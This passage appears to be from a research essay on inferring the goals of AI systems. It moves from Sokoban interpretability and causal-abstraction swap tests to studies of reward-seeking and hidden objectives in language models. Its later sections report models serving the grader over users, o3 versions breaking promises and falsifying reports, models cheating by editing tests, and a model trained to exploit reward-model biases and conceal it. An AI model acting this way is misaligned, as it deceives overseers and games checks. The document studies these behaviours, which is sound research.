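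The Sokoban network is a much better case. It extends routes according to the rules of the game, abandons those that fail and chooses between the rest, and interfering with these steps has the expected effects. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search in essentially the way one would define a planner. The network comes close to fitting this definition, although it handles each box separately instead of comparing complete solutions to a level.

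The evidence that the network has a distinct objective is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents. The Sokoban network represents the targets, and its path activity ranks the routes, but its preference for routes that end on targets seems to come from how all the kernels that start, extend and stop the trails are arranged together. Nobody has shown an edit, comparable to changing the delivery robot's 10 to −10, that makes the Sokoban network keep its boxes away from the targets while still planning competently. Whether the network meets the definition therefore depends on how separate we expect an objective to be from the search that uses it.

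The group's descriptions of the value function vary in strength. In its slides, the group calls it "sort of a value function", while the title of the conference paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), names the parts of the mechanism instead. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better, since the same activity both ranks a route and represents it.

Taufeeque and colleagues add that the network's values differ from its training reward in a harmless way, because the path activity leaves out the penalty of 0.1 per step. That may be true when the network chooses a route for a single box, but it sometimes pushes one box partway, moves a second and then returns to the first, apparently to save walking. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch boxes. They also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle,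 sometimes changes the plan for no obvious reason, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear label. The number of steps might therefore not affect a box's route but still affect which box the network pushes next.

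## Untrained networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues started with the parts of the Sokoban network and worked out what they do. Many researchers instead guess an algorithm first, then look for it inside a network. For a planner, the guess might be "score each candidate, then choose the highest", and finding the scores would reveal the evaluation criterion. The usual test is whether the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that under some mapping between the two, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

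Suppose a neural network chooses plans for the delivery robot, and we suspect that it uses Program 1's score, which is 10 points for a delivery minus one point per step. We test the network in two towns, where Program 1 would give these scores.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 6 | 4 | −3 | A |
| Second town | 1 | −2 | −3 | A |
| First town, with A's score from the second | 1 | 4 | −3 | B |

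The network picks A in both towns. We then run it on the first town again, but partway through we replace the activity we think holds A's score with the corresponding activity from the second town. If we have found the score, the network should now pick B, which it didn't pick in either town.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or swap accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. Guessing between two equally common answers would score about 50%.

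### Finding the activity to swap

In the simplest case, each score has its own neuron, but networks often spread information over several neurons. Ignoring plan C, suppose one neuron holds the sum of A's and B's scores, another holds A's score minus B's, and the network picks A if the second neuron is positive. The two neurons hold 10 and 2 in the first town, and −1 and 3 in the second. If we swap the values of either neuron, or both, between the towns, the second neuron stays positive, so the network still picks A.

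But half the sum of the two neurons' values is A's score, and half their difference is B's. We can therefore change A's score from 6 to 1 and leave B's at 4. The neurons' values become 5 and −3, and the network picks B.

An *alignment map* is a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into an equal number of new quantities. The experimenter assigns some of these to the algorithm's variables and leaves the rest unused. To make a swap, the experimenter converts the activity, replaces the chosen quantities, converts everything back and lets the network continue.

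Researchers usually find the map by training it. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the map until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, and then measures the map's accuracy on other swaps. It normally allows only rotations, a kind of linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

### The any-algorithm theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that gives the same outputs as a network matches it perfectly. The theorem covers all swaps that use values the network could produce from real inputs.

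1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of sentences and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
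5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The paper proves, for example, that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle for a language model with a very large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. Each town produces its own pattern of activity, so the pattern identifies the town. The map can encode the town's identity in each of its new quantities, including the one labelled "A's score". That quantity then determines A's score, because anyone who knows the town can calculate the score.

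After the swap, A's quantity holds the second town's number and the others hold the first town's. This combination never occurs in normal use, so the map can convert it into any activity pattern not already assigned to another combination. The algorithm would pick B here, so the map must convert it into a pattern that makes the network output B. An unused pattern is always available, because a layer's activity varies continuously and uncountably many patterns lead to each output, while only countably many combinations need one.

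The alignment map therefore computes all the scores. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some activity that leads to each output. A network that had memorised the route planner's 1,000-row table could also meet these conditions.

### Training maps for untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

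The first task is to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Small three-layer networks learned it almost perfectly. The main candidate algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, swap accuracy for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the earlier layers hold the comparisons in a more accessible form. With complex maps, swap accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of the trained networks. It passed 80% even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem.

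Another algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% whatever map was used. A complex map could reach over 99% on a training set of only 1,000 swaps, so the researchers suspect that the map was too small to learn the more complicated function that the full set required. The claim that untrained networks can be matched to any algorithm therefore applies to unlimited maps, not to the limited ones that people can train.

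In the second task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, and should then complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm determines whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and outputs the other name. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learn the task. With non-linear maps, swap accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models.

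The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect swap accuracy at every stage, including before training. As training went on, simpler maps gradually became sufficient, and eventually one or two layers gave a perfect match. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. Training seems to have moved computation from the map into the network, but the eight-layer map's score didn't reflect this change.

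### Two scores in one network

Swaps can in principle separate criteria that always lead to the same choices. Suppose we want to know whether a network uses Program 1's score or the 1-or-0 score, which gives the 1 to whichever plan Program 1 would choose. Plan A's 1-or-0 score is 1 in both towns, so if the network uses that score, swapping it changes nothing and the network will still pick A. If the network uses Program 1's score, it will pick B after the swap.

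Each hypothesis has its own alignment map. One map turns the swapped quantities into activity that leads to B, and the other turns them into activity that leads to A. If the hypotheses had to share a map, at most one of them could be right about this swap. With separate maps, by the theorem, both can reach 100%, so an experimenter could "find" either score in the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested two algorithms that always give the same answer, though neither was a planner. Their task had the same structure as asking whether a lunch includes bread along with soup or cheese. One algorithm checks for "bread and soup" and for "bread and cheese", and accepts either. The other checks for "bread" and for "soup or cheese", and requires both. They used swaps during training to teach one network the first algorithm and another network the second, then looked for both algorithms in both networks.

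| Method the network learned | Linear map, same method | Linear map, other method | Non-linear map, other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either combination | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Require both checks | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The experimenters knew which method they had trained in each case. Linear maps identified that method correctly, but non-linear maps matched the other method almost equally well.

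Several explanations can still fit a network even when the maps are more limited. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate this as "at least one, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough that they could list every possible explanation in some cases.

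They first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own, and found 85. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which gave over 45,000 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each passed the swap test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect placements between them.

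The task has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases that an explanation could get wrong. Training a network on several such tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last few layers alone.

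They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to control a network's output can use any explanation that allows this, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison with physics fits Programs 1 and 4, whose scores always rank the plans the same way, but it fits less well when two criteria have agreed in every town so far and would disagree in the next one.

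### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have debated a similar question about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from the object's states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. Putnam's argument covers objects as simple as rocks, and Searle used the example of a wall.

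In the first town, Program 1 scores A at 6, B at 4 and C at −3, then chooses A. Over four seconds, a rock lying in the sun passes through four slightly different states. If we label the first state "A scores 6", the second "B scores 4", the third "C scores −3" and the fourth "choose A", the rock has gone through every step of the program.

David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match what the program would have done in other circumstances. If plan A had needed 9 steps, Program 1 would have chosen B, but the rock would have warmed up in the same way. He also required the object to have separate parts that affect one another as the program's parts do.

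*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this reply precise with causal abstraction. So the swap test already checks the kind of counterfactual Chalmers asked for, and untrained language models can pass it.

The rock fails because its states don't depend on the roads, whereas a network's activity depends on its input and can preserve every detail of it. But the question "What would the network do if A's score were 1?" has no definite meaning without an alignment map to specify which change to the activity counts as changing A's score. If we choose the map so that the network's counterfactuals match the algorithm's, they match because of how we chose the map.

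Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that makes this easier to see. It does the task with two pairs of items, using two internal wires. The first wire records whether the first pair matches, but it doesn't connect to anything further. The second records the final answer, calculated directly from all four items, and the output copies it. No wire records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from these two. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too.

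Under this definition of "the second pair matches", the circuit behaves as if it compared each pair and then compared the results. Suppose both pairs match. Changing the first comparison to "no" while keeping the second at "yes" requires the map to change the answer wire as well as the first wire. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because the map changed the answer wire.

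Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm. On their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps we allow, and they don't settle which class is right. Counterfactuals rule out the rock as an implementation, but for a network the answer depends largely on the choice of maps.

### Allowing only linear maps

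The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the serial-number trick and the map for the circuit with the unused wire. The restriction assumes that networks store each variable along one direction in their activity, or in a flat space made up of a few directions.

There is considerable evidence that networks store features linearly. Geiger and colleagues list work that found linear representations of sentiment, grammar, game boards and much else, and in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. But researchers often build the assumption of linearity into their methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that three popular tools, including the rotation-based search, read a feature by projecting activity onto a line. Agreement between these tools is therefore weak evidence that networks store everything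 linearly.

Small networks trained to repeat sequences use the direction of their activity to store a symbol's identity and the size of that activity to store the symbol's position in the sequence. If a planner stored its scores this way, a linear search could miss them.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

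Suppose the pair of values is (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". The second number is negative in both cases, so the model continues with "is". A linear map can define a new variable along the diagonal between the two axes. Replacing the man's value on this diagonal with the woman's adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5), and the model now continues with "are". The swap makes it falsely appear that the model uses the woman's gender to choose a plural verb.

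The researchers found maps that produced this effect in a real language model, where unrelated directions of both kinds already exist, by using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to only two of the resulting quantities. They also proved that linear maps can always link two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

A more worrying case involved a variable that researchers might well expect to find, the carried 1 in addition. In 27 + 64, for example, the units add up to 11, so the 1 carries to the tens. Using a linear map, Sutter and colleagues found what looked like this variable in an 8-billion-parameter model, and swapping it changed the answer by 10, as predicted. But when they removed the two directions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, down from 99.1%. They call this strong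 evidence that the model doesn't need those directions, though not proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

A planning network could produce the same illusion. The Sokoban network probably tracks a plan's length to estimate future reward, not to choose a route. A linear map might link the tracked length to a direction that does affect the choice, which would make length look like part of the criterion.

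### A price for complexity

One alternative to banning non-linear maps is to accept them only when they improve accuracy enough to justify their extra complexity. This assumes that the network's actual encoding of a variable is simpler than the spurious encodings a map could produce. The sentence-completion results give this assumption some support, since simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task.

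If a linear map reaches 90% and a two-layer map reaches 99%, causal abstraction provides no way to decide whether the extra nine percentage points justify another layer. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, since a complicated probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. They proposed several ways to measure this trade-off but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the matter.

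Any fixed penalty for complex maps could also give the wrong result for a network that changes how it stores something. During training on the lunch-style task, linear maps got better and then worse at finding one of the methods in the later layers, while non-linear maps continued to find it. The network may have kept the method and switched to a more complicated encoding, although the researchers present this only as a hypothesis.

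One can also penalize the algorithm's complexity. If a network makes the same choice as the two-comparison algorithm on every input except one, it perfectly implements a second algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain and predict more. For a planner, this would mean treating an odd score in one town as a mistake rather than as part of its criterion. But simplicity didn't reliably separate Ruth's mistakes from her preferences, and Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation even for their tiny networks.

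### Names the map has never seen

The theorem's map is an extreme case of overfitting, so an obvious remedy is to test maps on new inputs. This test assumes that a network stores a variable the same way for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

In the main sentence-completion experiment, the test sentences were new but used some of the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well.

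This is the most encouraging result for swap tests, but the kind of new input matters. In the task with two pairs, complex maps still scored above 80% on random networks when tested on freshly generated items. In the lunch-style experiments, non-linear maps still matched each trained network to both methods, even though accuracy was measured on new examples. The test with new names involved only one algorithm, so it shows that generalisation can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but not that it can identify which of two algorithms a trained model uses.

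A stricter test for the delivery network would be to train one map for each of the two candidate scores on small towns, then test both maps in much larger towns. A map that had learned the serial numbers of small towns would probably fail. If both maps passed, the two scores would still be compatible, at least for towns of those sizes.

### Explaining the weights

The last reply is to explain how the network's weights calculate a score and use it, as Taufeeque and colleagues tried to do for Sokoban. This would show that the extra gender neuron has no effect, since it has no outgoing connections, and that the extra wire in the circuit is unused. The explanation has to follow existing connections, whereas a trained alignment map can create its own route from a variable to the output.

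This approach assumes that networks store and process information in parts whose jobs people can identify and describe. That was only partly true of the Sokoban network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. A complete list of weights would be an interpretation of this kind, leaving nothing out but explaining little.

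Méloux and colleagues had full access to the network's weights but still couldn't settle on a single explanation, because they could interpret the same neurons as different logic gates. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Even if an explanation of a planner's weights met these standards, researchers would still have to justify calling one of the planner's numbers a preference, because the same arithmetic can fit with the labels swapped.

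## Language models that may be serving a user, a grader or a stated goal

Researchers have not yet isolated a part of a large language model that searches through plans, or a part that scores them. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the same layers carry out all the computation. An experimenter who wants to change the scoring without changing the search therefore has no obvious place to intervene.

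Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If one ran the delivery robot, it might write that plan C is shortest but delivers nothing, so plan A is better. This text resembles a list of candidates with a score for each. The model might have compared the plans as it wrote, settled on A in its activations before it wrote a word, or done part of the comparison in its activations and part in the text.

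*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. The experimenter runs the model once with reasoning and once without. They then take activity from the second run, paste it into the first run at the positions of the written reasoning, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. As a control, they do the same at random positions elsewhere in the text. If the answer stays about as likely as before, the model probably didn't rely on what it wrote. If the answer becomes much less likely, the reasoning mattered, but we still don't know which considerations in it did.

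### Walking to a goal square

The easiest goals to study are those stated in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

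On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. These failures are better evidence of the model's ability than of its goal.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged their rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This counts against criteria like "go to the top right", which partly described the network that steered a mouse through mazes. But in every rotated grid, the same moves satisfy "reach the goal square", "do what the prompt asks" and "get marked correct".

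In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves on these grids, but 75% of them went towards the key. In a third set, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. We would expect about half if it had no preference between the routes, although it might have favoured that route even without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

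Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, whatever ranks the moves might assign value to the key itself. But the prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model might have taken the key in case it had overlooked a door. Telling the model that the grid had no door, or replacing the key with an umbrella, would help distinguish these explanations.

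### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's beliefs and plans by training probes on its activity just before and just after it reasoned. One probe received this activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right for about 70% of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a less flexible, linear probe. The maps recovered from the model's activity usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls.

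After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%. A second kind of probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. This probe got worse at predicting longer plans, however. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and it did so less often afterwards.

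On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered from the model. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal competently with a poor map. However, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal on an open floor, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make some mistakes look sensible. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the recovered map (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), so the probe must have missed something that the model used.

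Changing the moves was harder than predicting them. The researchers took activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and pasted it into the current run. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid.

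We can read the goal's rough location and parts of a plan from the model's activity, but nobody has shown that the model scores several routes and takes the best. A probe could also read the goal's location and a few upcoming moves from a system that stepped towards the goal until it met a wall, then tried going round.

### Moving a sub-goal from Python to C++

Later in 2026, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues had more success with editing. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, they gave a language model lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output indicates which job the model is about to do. Using this output, the model could describe the next job in ordinary language over 90% of the time, three tokens before it began the code.

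The researchers then copied the output from a run in Python into a run where the model was writing C++. The model did the job from the Python run in C++ in up to 96% of cases, although the scoring also gave credit for partial completion. The edit changed which job the model did and left its knowledge of C++ intact, which is roughly what we would want from replacing a preference.

But the prompt had already listed the jobs in order, so the model didn't need to choose between them. The heads carry something like "check for palindromes next". In the delivery robot, the equivalent would be "take plan A", which wouldn't show whether the robot had picked A for its length or its delivery.

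Sen Sharma and colleagues also doubt that the model maintains a goal while it works. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer, so it can't carry a state forward indefinitely. They propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works out what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through a job, the model switched to a different one. If this account is right, the lasting copy of the goal is in the prompt, and the network reconstructs it as it writes. A search inside the network for one stored criterion could then fail even if the model reliably pursues the stated goal.

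Removing the goal was harder than replacing it. When the researchers blocked the 122 heads from attending to the instructions, the model could still do most of the tasks. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250. Other heads can apparently take over, so a part may matter even if editing it changes nothing.

This makes some negative results hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readout that predicts how settled an agent is on its next action. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the truth, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. Attempts to control the action were much less successful. Skipping part of a layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but didn't steer it towards any particular alternative. Telling the agent to disregard its reasoning changed the action in 5.8% of cases and produced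 the intended one in 1.0%. The researchers had no edit already known to steer this model, so we can't tell whether the readout had found the wrong thing or the edits were too weak.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found something that looks more like a score. They trained a probe to predict, before a model begins its answer, whether the answer will be correct. The probe worked about as well when it read less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Setting the top 1% of these neurons to zero in a single early layer cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also tested factual questions in one of the layers and found little effect.

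Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Even if the neurons do represent the chance of success, the model may not use them to choose a solution, just as the Sokoban network probably didn't use its estimate of future reward to choose a route. A more direct test would be to raise this signal while the model considers one of two solutions and check whether it then chooses that one.

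### Teaching a model what its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader will give the same answer to every prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish these models by changing what they believe about the grader. The papers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

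The simplest way to change a model's belief about what its grader rewards is to put that information in the prompt. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4. But a model may recognise a test like this. In another transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that, so it would have appeared to be serving users when it was serving the grader. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario "metagaming", after tabletop players who use outside knowledge to choose their moves.

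The researchers therefore used training to change the beliefs.

1. They invented a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents on each party's preference, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so a model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.
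2. They trained one copy of the model they were testing on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared the code.

One of the styles concerned how to build a list in Python. A programmer can use a compact comprehension or a longer for-loop, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

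| What the model does | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the grader | Comprehensions | Loops | 100 points |
| Serves users | Loops | Comprehensions | −100 points |
| Always writes comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | 0 |

An earlier design, in which the documents described only one party, didn't work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposite preferences largely blocks this inference.

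This is closely related to the roadworks test on the route planner, except that the researchers changed only the model's information about the grader, not the grader itself. Setting the beliefs to opposite values shows which one the model's choice depends on.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each copy. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers blame the training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. That is plausible, and the copy did favour users more than the original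 model did. But we still can't use this copy to confirm that the method would recognise a model that serves users on those tasks.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

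### Four versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version to cover three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party it was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, however, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's gap over users had grown.

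They also used the method to study honesty. In one task, the model needed a restricted tool to finish the job, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
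| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second in the early version, and nearly 70 times as high in the late version. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

The late version broke its promise nearly ten times as often when the leadership wanted honesty as when the grader did. This is strong evidence against the view that it kept its promises simply because it, or its developers, valued honesty. If either were the whole explanation, the model should have been at least as honest in the first case as in the second.

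### What else could explain the gap?

The later versions might just have been better at recalling the documents, since they mentioned the preferences more often even when they reasoned for the same length of time. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The average gap still almost certainly grew. But on ten of the 14 tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early version's answers, so the comparison uses a small and perhaps unusual sample.

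Another possibility is that graders are more closely associated with programming than users or company leaders are. Getting better at programming might then make a model rely more on what it had learned about graders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with programming, but they have not run that test. The similar results on the honesty tasks make this explanation less likely, though those tasks involved computer work too.

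The model might also treat the grader as evidence of what OpenAI really wants. A new employee whose boss praises caution but promotes only fast workers may decide that the company values speed. Similarly, a model could read that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, notice that the company's grader rewards finishing by any means, and take the grader as the better evidence. It would then be serving its developers as it understood them. One could test this by adding documents that describe what the grader rewards as a mistake that OpenAI regrets but hasn't yet corrected. A model that was trying to serve OpenAI should then stop following the grader, while one that served the grader should keep following it.

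Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as preventing further training from changing it. Both will follow the grader while it has power over them. Experimenters could tell them apart by teaching the model that a grader will still score its answers but that nobody will use the scores. Only a model that values approval for its own sake would then have a reason to seek a high score.

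The evidence is also limited because all four versions came from one training run. The test requires training a new copy of the model, which might change more than the intended beliefs. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model doesn't follow its grader or that the training didn't work.

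Despite these reservations, I think the experiment is better evidence of these models' criteria than the studies that only read their activity. It uses a situation in which serving the grader and serving someone else require different actions, and it doesn't depend on the model being candid. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%.

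The belief experiment doesn't show whether there is a score inside the model, or where it would be. Højmark and colleagues do report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and that steering against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model uses this representation. But we would expect a lower reward whether the steering made the model care less about the grader or only made it less aware of one.

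### A model with a known secret

In the o3 experiments, nobody knew beforehand which criterion the model used. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues knew their model's criterion because they had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

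Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version of the auditing game model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases, leaving out the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

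An auditor might notice that a model adds chocolate to hummus, gives needless decimal places and ends unrelated answers with film recommendations. To get from these dispositions to a criterion, the auditor would need one explanation that covers all of them and predicts what the model will do about a bias it was never trained to exploit. There are at least three candidates.

| What the model may have learned | Exploits the five biases kept out of practice | Exploits a new bias described in the prompt |
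|---|---|---|
| A list of practised habits | No | No |
| Do what the documents said reward models like | Yes | No |
| Do whatever reward models like | Yes | Yes |
| What the Llama model did | Yes | Only slightly more than when someone else had the preference |

The third candidate is the objective the experimenters intended. To test it, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to reward models and when the article named another source, such as a mathematician. The Llama model showed little difference, but in a version based on Anthropic's Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

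The researchers conclude that the Llama model has internalised the objective. I think the results fit the second candidate better, although they don't rule out the third. The model may have disbelieved the article or failed to connect it with the question, which is why Højmark and colleagues preferred to change beliefs by training. One could use their method here by training two copies of the finished model on documents that attribute opposite preferences to reward models.

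The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the practised biases more but the other five less than before. That looks much more like a list of habits, even though the researchers had the same objective in mind.

Asking the model doesn't establish which criterion it uses. Before the last stage of training, it readily attributed its odd behaviour to the biases of reward models. But it had learned this explanation from the documents, so it could have repeated the explanation even if it was false. After the last stage, it almost never mentioned the biases, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

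The model's internal activity offers some support for a single explanation of its habits. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features, and found one feature that became active when the model exploited several quite different biases. The feature also responded to the training documents. They take this as a sign of a common mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't report changing it to see whether the habits would disappear together.

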